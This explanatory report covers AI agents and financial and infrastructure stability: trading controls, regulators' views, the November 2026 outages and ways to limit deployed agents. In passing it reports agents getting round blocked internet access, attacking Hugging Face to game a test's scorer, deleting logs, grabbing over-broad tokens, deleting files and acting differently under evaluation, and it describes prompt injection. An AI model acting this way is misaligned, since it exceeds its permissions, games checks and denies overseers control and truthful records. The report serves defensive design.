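The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that would take them or a customer past preset credit or capital limits. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price, their size or their duplication of earlier orders. Knight's settlement was the first enforcement case under the rule.

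Exchanges add their own controls. Under American rules introduced after the flash crash, price bands prevent a share from trading too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5% in either direction for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If the fall reaches 20%, trading ends for the day.

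Suppose an AI agent misreads its instructions and buys shares in the wrong companies, in ordinary amounts and at market prices.

| Control | Trigger | Effect on this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Check on each order | Unusual size or price, or a duplicate | None |
| Position or capital limit | Total holdings and open orders pass a set amount | Stops it at the limit |
| Loss limit | Losses pass a set amount | Stops it, but only after the loss |
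| Kill switch | A person or a monitoring program decides to use it | Stops it once the fault is noticed |
| Price band | The share price moves too far, too fast | None, unless its buying moves the price sharply |
| Market-wide halt | The whole market falls 7% | None |

The order check and the price band both work only if a bad order looks abnormal. Knight had a control of this kind, which kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It wouldn't have stopped bad orders at prices inside that range, and it didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

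A limit on total positions is a better safeguard against an AI agent than checks on individual orders, because it works whatever each order looks like. An agent whose large order was rejected might split it into smaller ones, much as OpenAI's agents looked for a new route to the internet after staff closed the first. The limit has to cover every account the agent can use and sit outside the model.

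Knight could also have compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders going in. A program that received 212 orders and sent out millions was obviously faulty. This check would work for an agent that carries out customers' orders, but an agent that manages a portfolio decides how much to buy, so there is no original order to compare with. Its owner would have to turn the mandate into fixed limits, such as a list of permitted shares and a maximum amount per day.

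A kill switch doesn't reverse anything either. When Knight finally stopped SMARS, it still had billions of dollars of positions to get rid of.

### What regulators expect from trading agents

The Bank of England has published more on this than most central banks. Its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, set out its approach in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) and a year later identified trading and payments as the most important uses of agents. Members of parliament accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed and told them it was running simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

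So far, trading firms seem to use agents mainly for research, programming, surveillance and other lower-risk work, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. One reason is that firms find it hard to predict what a model will do when market conditions change. The Bank expects firms to rely on agents more directly if the agents start to outperform older models in tests.

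The summer survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found wider use across finance as a whole. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of the firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within defined restrictions at 46% of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22% and had broad autonomy at 2%. Again, the figures don't show how much money the agents can move.

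In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents could make a market fall worse if they responded in the same way to the same trigger. She argued that the danger would be greater if their objectives had also drifted from the original goals. She raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

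Such a switch would be hard to design. To stop only the AI models, an exchange would have to know which orders came from them. Halting all trading is simpler, but it would also prevent investors who urgently needed to sell from doing so. Breeden doubts that a person can realistically approve every action an agent takes, so most of the control would probably have to come from automatic limits.

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. The committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, according to Business Quarter.

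The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. They cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling. These are sensible, but most concern how a firm manages its own systems. In the flash crash, each program worked as its owner intended, so good management at every firm might not have prevented it.

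### Payments and bank runs

Payments raise a different problem, which the International Monetary Fund described in April 2026. AI systems are probabilistic, so the same request can produce different results, but a payment system has to produce one clear and legally certain outcome. A bank can reduce this problem by letting an agent propose a payment and having conventional software carry it out. The bank still has to know whether the customer authorised the agent to make that payment, and who must repay the money if the customer did not.

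Regulators also worry about agents that work properly. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that legitimate agents acting for bank customers could accelerate a bank run. If thousands of customers ask their agents to keep their savings safe, and the agents see a report that the bank is in trouble, each agent would be doing what its customer wants by moving the money. None of the agents would be rogue, but together they could empty the bank before its managers or the central bank had time to arrange support. Price bands and limits on share orders wouldn't help because they don't apply to deposits.

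Barr's concern is a forecast, and the Federal Reserve's survey does little to support it. In the survey for its latest stability report, 87% of contacts named AI as an important risk, but their worries included cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies and a fall in AI share prices, so the figure doesn't measure concern about agents specifically.

### Experiments with AI traders

Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested whether language models herd when they trade in 2025. They adapted an experiment that other researchers had run with financial professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Traders act in turn and can see what earlier traders did, so they have to choose between their own clue and the crowd. The models relied on their own clues more than people had, which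 suggests they might cause fewer bubbles. But the researchers could also get them to herd by telling them to maximise profit in a setting where following others was profitable.

The traders in that experiment had different clues. In a real market, many agents might read the same news story at the same moment, draw the same conclusion and sell together without copying each other. The experiment provides little evidence about that danger.

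Another worry is collusion. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found some evidence for collusion in a simulated market. Their traders were simple self-learning programs with inside knowledge of an asset's value and no way to communicate. The programs still learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised all their profits at other investors' expense.

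The trading programs came to hold back in two ways. When prices were fairly predictable, each program learned to hold back as long as the price suggested that the others were doing the same. When prices were noisy, aggressive trading sometimes lost money by bad luck, and the programs gave it up too soon. The second way is especially awkward for regulators because it involves nothing like an agreement. It isn't clear how far the result applies to language models, which don't learn from thousands of repeated trades in the same way.

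The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, a closer test that puts agents built on language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. It is designed so that central banks can study which features of the agents' design lead to herding.

### Do shared models make crashes likelier?

Funds that rely on the same model can be much more likely to sell at the same time. Suppose 20 funds each have a 5% chance of deciding to sell heavily on a given day. If they decide independently, the chance that at least ten sell on the same day is about one in 90 million. If they all use one model and it always gives them the same answer, the chance is one in 20. The average number of sellers is one a day in both cases, so a regulator who watched only the average would see no difference.

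Real funds would fall somewhere between these extremes. Two firms can use the same model with different instructions, data and portfolios, and a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, as the nuclear-crisis tests showed. The large share of financial firms that use OpenAI's models is therefore weak evidence that they would trade alike.

A better counterargument is that similar selling often doesn't cause a crash. In autumn 2022, British pension funds and insurers sold government bonds so quickly that the market stopped working properly and the Bank of England had to intervene. In spring 2026, hedge funds that held similar positions sold about twice as much by value, according to the Bank's July report, and the market continued to function. The earlier sales took place mostly in a single week, while the hedge funds sold over a month and other investors were ready to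 buy. In both episodes, investors acted alike without AI causing them to.

This is a good reason to doubt that shared models alone can cause a crash. But the comparison suggests that speed matters a lot, and agents could shorten a month of selling to a day or less. Shared models probably do make crashes somewhat more likely if many agents can trade without approval, many of their owners have borrowed heavily, and few other investors are willing to buy. Only 2% of surveyed British firms give agents broad autonomy, so the first condition doesn't yet seem to hold.

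Giving every firm a different model wouldn't remove the risk either. The programs in the flash crash belonged to different firms and followed different strategies, and the crash came from how they responded to one another.

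## The November 2026 outages: how one technical fault becomes an economic loss

Firms that don't share an AI model can still share a weakness if they rely on the same email service, air traffic network or bank. Between 12 and 16 November 2026, failures at Microsoft, the US air traffic control system and JPMorgan Chase interrupted email, flights and payments for millions of people. No public evidence links an AI agent to any of these failures, but they are the best recent guide to what an economy loses when a widely used service stops. The loss would be much the same if an agent had stopped the service.

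### Email, flights and payments

Microsoft 365, which includes the email service Exchange Online and the meeting app Teams, had an outage on Thursday 12 November. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, it lasted just under 24 hours, and most affected users couldn't open their mailboxes. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of that time. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries. In Britain the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, family doctors' practices and community services. Some operations were called off, some staff went back to paper records, and urgent cancer referrals were disrupted.

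The next afternoon, radar feeds and radio links became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between US airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the centres, stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* explains that old network equipment was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Some radar and radio kept working, so controllers could land the aircraft already flying.

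The official explanation took almost three weeks to settle and is still preliminary. On 1 December the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. The technician came back on 13 November, unaware that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault, and eventually forced the installation through. This caused a flood of messages on a backup copper line, which spread across the network. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

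A day later Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed L3Harris for the router's configuration and cited poor monitoring of the network. He conceded that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that his department then asked its inspector general to investigate the company, which has promised to cooperate. The last ground stop on this scale, in January 2023, also began with contractors. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that they had deleted critical files. Several coding agents have since made similar deletions.

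The FAA counts about 12,462 cancelled flights for 13 November, including 9,082 by major airlines, while Gulf News' *Microsoft, FAA, and Chase outages highlight vulnerabilities in critical systems* cites about 9,200 from the tracking service FlightAware. The FAA probably counted more small operators, since its figure for major airlines is close to FlightAware's total. The FAA cautions that the ground stop did not cause every cancellation, so neither number measures its effect alone.

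JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble processing transactions on Monday 16 November. It blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems", according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. An FBI official quoted by Fox Business traced the bug to a software release from earlier that day, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Transactions were going through normally by the evening. Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* reports that customers of other banks had delays only on payments to or from Chase.

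### Denials, and the suspicion that remained

Microsoft quickly said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI". Its later post-incident report also ruled out AI tools as a cause, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the ground stop. The FAA had recently introduced an AI tool called SMART, but Duffy said it played no role.

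JPMorgan's denial was narrower. In its statement, the bank ruled out a cyberattack but didn't mention AI, so outsiders can't tell whether an AI tool helped write the faulty release.

Several specialists doubted that so many failures in one week were chance, especially after Apple, Marriott, United Airlines and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages too. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) quotes T.J. Marlin, head of Guardrail Technologies, who called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or AI system. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, thought a common cause very unlikely but wouldn't rule it out. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial*, Rajiv Garg, a business professor at Emory University, said he suspected careless use of AI but had seen no sign of a link.

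Coincidence is more likely than Marlin suggests. If 1,000 organisations are prominent enough for an outage to make national news, and each has one every five years, there will be almost four a week. If the outages are unrelated, about one week in five will have six or more. Reporters were also looking for further failures after the first two, so a brief fault at Marriott got more attention than it would have in a quiet week. Two failures as large as Microsoft's and the FAA's on consecutive days are much rarer, but their causes, a software fix from July and a router in Arkansas, have no visible connection.

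The early denials did little to reassure people. Bri Frost of the security company Cloud Range said that organisations almost always start by ruling out a cyberattack, usually before they have finished investigating (Sunnucks, 2026, *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*). Four days after the ground stop, Duffy was still saying that the root cause was unclear, but Bedford had already ruled out AI.

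AI may have contributed indirectly to one of the smaller outages. In October, AI tools helped find serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said this patching had caused a classified NSA network to fail on 17 November, according to *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. Senator Mark Warner thinks the same pressure to patch explains many of the outages, but there is little evidence of this for the three large ones. The FAA was replacing a copper line that was due to be discontinued, and neither Microsoft nor JPMorgan has said what its faulty software was meant to do.

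### How Microsoft's servers overloaded one another

Microsoft's account describes a cascade in unusual detail. The failure began in its gateway servers, the machines that pass users' requests on to services such as Exchange. Charles Lamanna, the executive who published the explanation, named three causes, which ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) sets out. In order, the events were:

1. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a fix on the gateway servers that contained a hidden defect. Under certain heavy loads, parts of the processor had to wait for one another until the server stopped responding. Tests missed this because they used different traffic and less powerful machines, on which the problem was milder.
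2. On 11 November an unrelated fault took nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service.
3. At 01:07 UTC the next day, an automatic system moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also handled Exchange. This was a routine step.
4. About 15 hours later, as American traffic peaked, some servers hit the defect and stopped. Software redirected their work to the remaining servers, and many of those stopped too.

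In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. El Cronista applies that figure to North America only. Barriers between parts of the network should have kept the failure local, but a separate fault disabled them.

A small model helps to explain why the combination was so damaging. It is an illustration, not Microsoft's own analysis. Let *u* be the utilisation, meaning the share of total capacity in use when all the servers are working, and let *f* be the share of servers that are out. The others have to carry:

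load on each remaining server = u / (1 − f)

With 14% of the servers out, overload begins when utilisation passes 86%. The table uses two invented levels of traffic.

| Servers out | Load on the rest at 70% utilisation | Load on the rest at 88% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 88% |
| 14% | 81% | 102% |
| 30% | 100% | 126% |
| 50% | 140% | 176% |
| 80% | 350% | 440% |

The system can handle the loss of 14% of its servers or the higher level of traffic, but not both at once. Once the load passes 100%, more servers fail and the load on the rest increases, as shown down the right-hand column.

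Lamanna says that Microsoft had enough spare capacity and that losing 14% of its total capacity had no effect on its own, which fits the left-hand column. But the extra load set off the defect, probably while the servers still appeared to have capacity to spare. If a defect makes servers stall at 70% of their rated capacity, a 14% loss causes trouble when utilisation beforehand is as low as 0.70 × 0.86, or about 60%. Staff who watched only the utilisation figure would have thought they had a safe margin.

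The bottom row also helps explain why recovery was slow. A restarted server immediately faced several times the work it could handle, so it failed again. Engineers had to take servers out in groups, restart them, install a repair, restart them again and let traffic back gradually. They also spent about three hours establishing that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not fix the problem quickly because the defect was several months old.

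At the FAA, the faulty connection itself produced the extra load by flooding the network with messages. JPMorgan's failure doesn't seem to have been a cascade, since other banks' systems kept working and only their dealings with Chase slowed down.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A common-mode failure, in which many machines fail from the same fault, can do as much damage as a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. About 8.5 million of them crashed, and crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft put this at less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

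CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. A kill switch that worked within minutes would have spared some machines, but it couldn't have repaired those that had already crashed. Staff had to fix many of them by hand, so most of the cost came from recovery.

Estimates of that cost differ widely. Within days, Patrick Anderson, whose consultancy Anderson Economic Group specialises in the cost of strikes and business interruptions, expected it to be far more than $1 billion (Nam, 2024, *‘Microsoft IT outage could cost over $1 billion’*). According to TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions*, Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures cloud services, put the cost at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies and about $15 billion worldwide. The estimates don't strictly conflict, since Anderson gave a minimum and Parametrix's lower figure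 covers only those 500 companies. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only $540 million to $1.1 billion of the $5.4 billion.

The effect on hospitals is better documented than the effect on most other businesses. Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego had already been scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems for other research, so they could compare the day of the outage with normal days. They reported in *JAMA Network Open* in July 2025 that 759 (34%) of the 2,232 American hospitals they could measure had lost at least one network service. They identified 239 of the 1,098 failed services as directly related to patient care, such as health records and fetal monitoring. Most came back within six hours.

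CrowdStrike objected that the researchers hadn't checked whether the hospitals used its software, and that Microsoft's Azure cloud had an outage at around the same time. Some of the 759 hospitals may have had disruptions with another cause. The study could also have missed some affected hospitals, because a scan from outside can't detect a crashed computer on a ward. The study didn't measure harm to patients.

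### Losses as a share of the economy

Anderson Economic Group estimated that the November 2026 Microsoft outage cost about $7 billion worldwide and the ground stop $1.9 billion. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that, by the group's count, November was the second-costliest month for disruptions this century. The Microsoft estimate is about 15 times Knight Capital's loss. Amazon's Kiro outage, by contrast, disabled one cost-reporting tool in part of China.

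Such estimates are rough. The $7 billion figure is based on the assumption that about 420 million people were affected, which is close to Microsoft 365's entire user base. That works out to about $17 each, which is plausible for an office worker who lost an hour or two but too high for someone who rarely checks email. Cuthbertson writes in *Microsoft outage is ‘one of the most economically damaging in history’* that nobody can measure the total accurately.

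Even if the estimates are right, the losses are small relative to the American economy. The firm attributes $6.1 billion of the damage from the two failures to the United States, which produces roughly $30 trillion a year, or $82 billion a day. The loss is about 7% of one day's output, or 0.02% of a year's.

Economists have a standard way to estimate how much a fault in one industry matters to the whole economy. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy and for small changes:

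percentage change in GDP ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage change in the industry's productivity

Suppose an industry has sales of $1.2 trillion a year, which is 4% of GDP. If a fault makes it 10% less productive for a year, GDP falls by 4% × 10% = 0.4%, or $120 billion. If the fault lasts only a day, the loss is about $330 million. The theorem uses total sales because other industries use this industry's output in their own products, so a fault here affects them too.

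Under Hulten's rule, two industries with the same sales matter equally. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi challenged that conclusion in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), which compares electricity production with Walmart. If Walmart closed, its customers could shop elsewhere, but a factory without electricity has to stop. When an input that buyers can't replace becomes scarce, each remaining unit becomes more valuable, so each further loss does more harm. Hulten's rule leaves this out because it treats an industry's importance as fixed. Baqaee and Farhi found that accounting for this change in importance almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

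The difference is easy to see in a simple example. Assume that an input normally accounts for 4% of spending and is hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. (At an elasticity of 0 buyers can't replace it at all, and at 1 they can replace it fairly easily.) If *a* is the share of the input still available, total output as a share of normal is:

output = (0.04 × a⁻⁴ + 0.96)^(−1/4)

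| Share of the input lost | Fall in output, by Hulten's rule | Fall in output if the input is hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 1% | 2% |
| 50% | 2% | 11% |

Hulten's rule is nearly right for a small fault but misses most of the damage from a large one. The Microsoft outage may be an example. The division that sells Microsoft 365 had sales of about $121 billion in the year to June 2025, or $330 million a day. Anderson Economic Group's estimate of the loss from a one-day outage is more than 20 times that. Email may be much harder to replace than its price suggests, or the estimate may be too high.

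### Lost output, delayed output and lost confidence

An outage costs the economy less if people can catch up afterwards. Microsoft found no business emails that had been permanently lost, partly because it extended the time its servers kept trying to deliver a message from 24 hours to 48. A contract signed on Friday instead of Thursday is delayed output, and may not affect GDP for the month. Output is lost when a hotel room or operating theatre sits empty, because that time can't be used later.

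In November 2025 the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 airports because it was short of air traffic controllers. Airlines for America, the industry's lobby group, estimated in its *News Updates* (2025) that a 10% cut would cost the economy between $285 million and $580 million a day, depending on how many passengers the airlines could rebook. The same cancelled flights could therefore cost about twice as much if other planes were already full.

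As an outage goes on, the harm per day may fall because people find substitutes, such as telephones and other messaging apps. But people also run out of savings, stock and chances to catch up, which can raise the daily harm. American hospitals could wait a day for an insurer's payment, but after four weeks without Change Healthcare, many needed loans to pay for wages and medicines.

Lost confidence could be more damaging than either, because it changes what people do after engineers have fixed the fault. If enough customers doubt that their bank will work tomorrow, they may withdraw money today and cause the shortage they feared.

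There were only faint signs of this in November. One traveller stranded by the ground stop told FOX 5 Atlanta that she had stocked up on supplies. JPMorgan's shares were down 2.6% on the afternoon of its outage, while Bank of America's were down 2.4% and Wells Fargo's 2.2%, according to The Straits Times' *JPMorgan works to fix ‘technical issue’ that triggers online banking delays*. Investors may have worried about the whole banking system, but bank shares could also have fallen for an unrelated reason. Chase's customers kept access to their money and payments were normal by evening, so there was little time for a run to start.

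A costly outage becomes economic instability when repairs alone can't stop the damage, for instance because firms have run out of cash or customers have stopped trusting their banks. The November failures were not close to causing this. A longer outage might, particularly if it hit electricity or payments, which other industries can't easily replace.

### Amodei's warning

In a September 2026 essay calling for the industry to slow down, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents able to take over the internet could be only six to 12 months away. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) reports his estimate of the possible damage as billions of dollars, but other versions of the warning put it at hundreds of billions. Ordinary software faults already cost billions, but no past outage has come close to hundreds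 of billions.

| Event | Estimated loss | Compared with a year of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Ground stop, November 2026 | $1.9 billion | 0.006% |
| Microsoft outage, November 2026 (worldwide) | $7 billion | 0.02% |
| North American blackout, August 2003 (adjusted for inflation) | $10.7 billion | 0.04% |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 (worldwide) | $15 billion | 0.05% |
| An invented attack in the range of the larger warning | $300 billion | 1% |

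A loss of $300 billion equals about 43 Microsoft outages. By Hulten's rule, an attack causing that loss would have to completely shut down an industry with sales equal to 4% of GDP, and keep it shut for three months. If the industry's product were as hard to replace as in the example above, halving its supply would cost the economy about $9 billion a day and reach $300 billion in roughly a month. A loss that large is therefore conceivable, but it requires a vital service to stay down for weeks. Repairs to the services in the table took hours or days for most users, and nobody was trying to undo them.

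Large losses can also pass without a crisis if they are spread thinly enough. Oxford Economics' *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026), produced with the software company Splunk, estimates that downtime costs the world's 2,000 largest companies $600 billion. The estimate relies on a survey of executives, and Splunk sells tools to prevent downtime, so the true figure may well be lower. But if the estimate is even roughly right, large companies already absorb losses of this size.

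Amodei's critics mostly doubt that agents could keep an attack going. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Gulf News that today's most capable models need huge data centres, so an agent would have very few places to copy itself to. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of new technologies, replies that an agent could rent computing power from a cloud provider or use someone's computers without the owner noticing. This is possible, but a model that needs that much computing power would be hard to hide, as with the self-copying military agents that Dubber and Lazar describe.

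Thickstun's objection has limits too, because an agent doesn't have to copy itself to do damage. It could spread ordinary malicious code, as people did with NotPetya, while the model stayed on its developer's computers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside OpenAI. Criminals already use agents in attacks. In November the FBI warned that hackers had used ARTEX, a tool built on language models, against energy, health and financial organisations since at least August, in some cases gaining privileged access in under three hours. Those agents weren't rogue, since they did what the attackers wanted.

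Two other critics blame the Hugging Face attack on carelessness: Vishal Misra of Columbia University and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council. Even if they are right, a careless company's agents could shut down a payment system as thoroughly as a malicious company's.

It would not be very surprising if an agent caused billions of dollars of damage within Amodei's six to 12 months, since a single bad update has done as much. To cause hundreds of billions in damage, agents would have to keep a service such as electricity or payments down for weeks while engineers worked to restore it, and there is no public case of an agent doing that for even a day.

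## The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026: how to limit a deployed agent

In most of the accidents at companies that chose to use an agent, the agent relied on access that the company had given it or left unsecured. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, gives the most detailed official advice on limiting that access. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five partner agencies, including CISA and the US National Security Agency. All six agencies are from the countries of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

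The Five Eyes agencies mainly advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since an organisation might be able to simplify or drop the process.

This advice fits poorly with the rest of the document. The agencies begin by noting that agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence, and later explain how to approve an agent's high-stakes actions. They probably expect many organisations to go further than they advise.

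### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented example.

| Risk | The agencies' example | A similar documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege: the agent can do more than its task needs | An attacker takes over a purchasing agent and approves payments | The PocketOS agent found a token that covered the whole account |
| Design and configuration: the set-up is insecure | A support agent relies on old permission decisions, which lets an attacker reach billing and refunds | An Ontario hospital never removed a former doctor from a meeting invitation |
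| Behaviour: the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent disables security updates to keep servers running | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to study a test's scoring program |
| Structure: connected agents spread errors | Agents pass an unclear subtask back and forth until the system slows down, then accept invented results as true | OpenAI's agents drew others into the attack through a message board |
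| Accountability: nobody can tell who or what caused a result | Several agents handle a payment, and their scattered logs hide which one made the mistake | Hospital agents work under doctors' logins |

The groups overlap. The PocketOS agent had too much access, but it also went looking for that access, which is a behaviour problem.

### The procurement agent: identity and permissions

In the privilege example, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can now change contracts and approve payments. These actions are logged as the trusted agent's, which delays detection. Security specialists call a trusted program a confused deputy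 when someone without authority gets it to act for them.

The agencies don't redesign this agent, but their best practices are detailed enough to guide a redesign. The redesign below follows them, using invented amounts and adding some measures from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) of Australia's Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government.

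The redesigned agent has its own login, with cryptographic keys that no person or other agent shares. The company keeps a register of approved agents and refuses access to any agent that isn't on it. With a separate login, the company can tell the agent's actions from those of staff and can cut off the agent without locking anyone else out. The separate login wouldn't have stopped this attacker, who was working through the real agent.

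The agent's permissions are narrow and short-lived. For each purchase, it gets a credential that lets it read one supplier's contract and prepare one order. The credential expires when the job is done. This practice, called least privilege, gives an agent only the access its current task needs. A thief could do little with such a credential and would have to use it quickly. If the PocketOS token had expired once the company finished setting up its web domains, the agent that found it could not have used it.

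Software outside the model checks every action against the current rules, because permissions can change during a task. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

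The software also checks who made the request. If another agent asks for a payment, the software looks up whether that agent has the authority to order one, because a request from a trusted agent isn't proof of authority. This check stops a confused deputy attack, at least when the attacker has less authority than the agent it is trying to use.

### Limits, separation and records

The payment system enforces limits of $2,000 per invoice and $10,000 a day, and pays only the accounts on a supplier list that the agent can't edit. As in share trading, the daily limit matters more, because an agent or an attacker could split a large payment into smaller ones. If staff take three days to notice a fault, the company can lose at most $30,000 in payments, whatever went wrong inside the model.

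The original agent could read confidential contracts, receive messages from strangers and send messages out. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) quotes a warning about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, that calls this combination a "lethal trifecta". An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent with all three abilities send out private data. For this reason, Krebs on Security (2026) calls careful isolation a core tenet of securing agents.

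The redesign therefore divides the work between two agents and ordinary payment software. The first agent reads suppliers' emails and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the invoice number and amount, but has no access to contracts or money. The second agent sees only the form and prepares the order, and the software makes the payment. A hidden instruction can't easily pass through a field that accepts only a number, but a false amount still could, so the payment software compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record.

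Software outside the agents also keeps the logs, where the agents can't change or delete them. This protects the evidence if an agent or attacker tries to cover its tracks, as some of OpenAI's agents did. But even intact logs would have looked normal in the procurement example, because the attacker was using the agent's real identity. The company needs to compare the logs with an independent record, so that a payment with no matching staff request raises an alert. The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs can be very long and repetitive, which makes important entries hard to find.

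### Reversal, rollout and stopping

The contract system keeps the old version of anything the agent changes, and each payment goes out after a one-day delay. Fixing a mistake then takes some staff time instead of losing the company money, as long as somebody notices it during that day. After that, the company needs others to cooperate, because it can't force a supplier to take back goods that have already shipped.

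Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential document to a supplier, so a person approves them beforehand. The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval, because the agent could misjudge the action that most needs review.

The company introduces the agent in stages. For the first month it only drafts orders, and staff compare the drafts with the orders they would have placed. The agent can then pay existing suppliers up to $200, and later up to the full limit. If the tests missed an error, it will probably appear while the agent can still do little damage.

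The agencies don't specify how much evidence justifies moving to the next stage. A clean record proves little unless it covers thousands of varied orders, as with the switching plans for a power grid. The agencies also warn that models may behave differently during an evaluation, so a clean trial is weaker evidence if the agent can detect that it is being tested.

Staff can stop the agent without its cooperation by cancelling its credentials and freezing its queue of payments. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent may have started other agents, which can keep running after the first one stops. The stop signal has to reach those agents too, and each should have a time limit in case the signal fails. The company practises and times the whole procedure while its buyers place orders by hand. Without practice, it might learn only in an emergency that nobody can cancel the credentials when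 one employee is away.

### What a human reviewer catches

Human approval is the easiest of these measures to overestimate. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 0.5% of them are harmful, and a reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones:

harmful actions missed per day = 1,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5

One harmful action gets through every two days, or about 180 a year. Even that rate requires the reviewer to judge an action every 29 seconds for eight hours a day.

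A catch rate of 90% is also optimistic. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, the rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a long coding session. At 5%, nearly all of the five daily harmful actions would go ahead.

Now suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 actions are irreversible, and that these are as likely to be harmful as the rest.

| Actions reviewed | Harmful actions caught | Irreversible harm missed | Reversible harm that goes ahead |
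|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90% | 1 every 100 days | 1 every 2 days |
| All 1,000 | 5% | 1 every 11 days | 4.7 a day |
| The 20 irreversible ones | 17% | 1 every 12 days | 4.9 a day |
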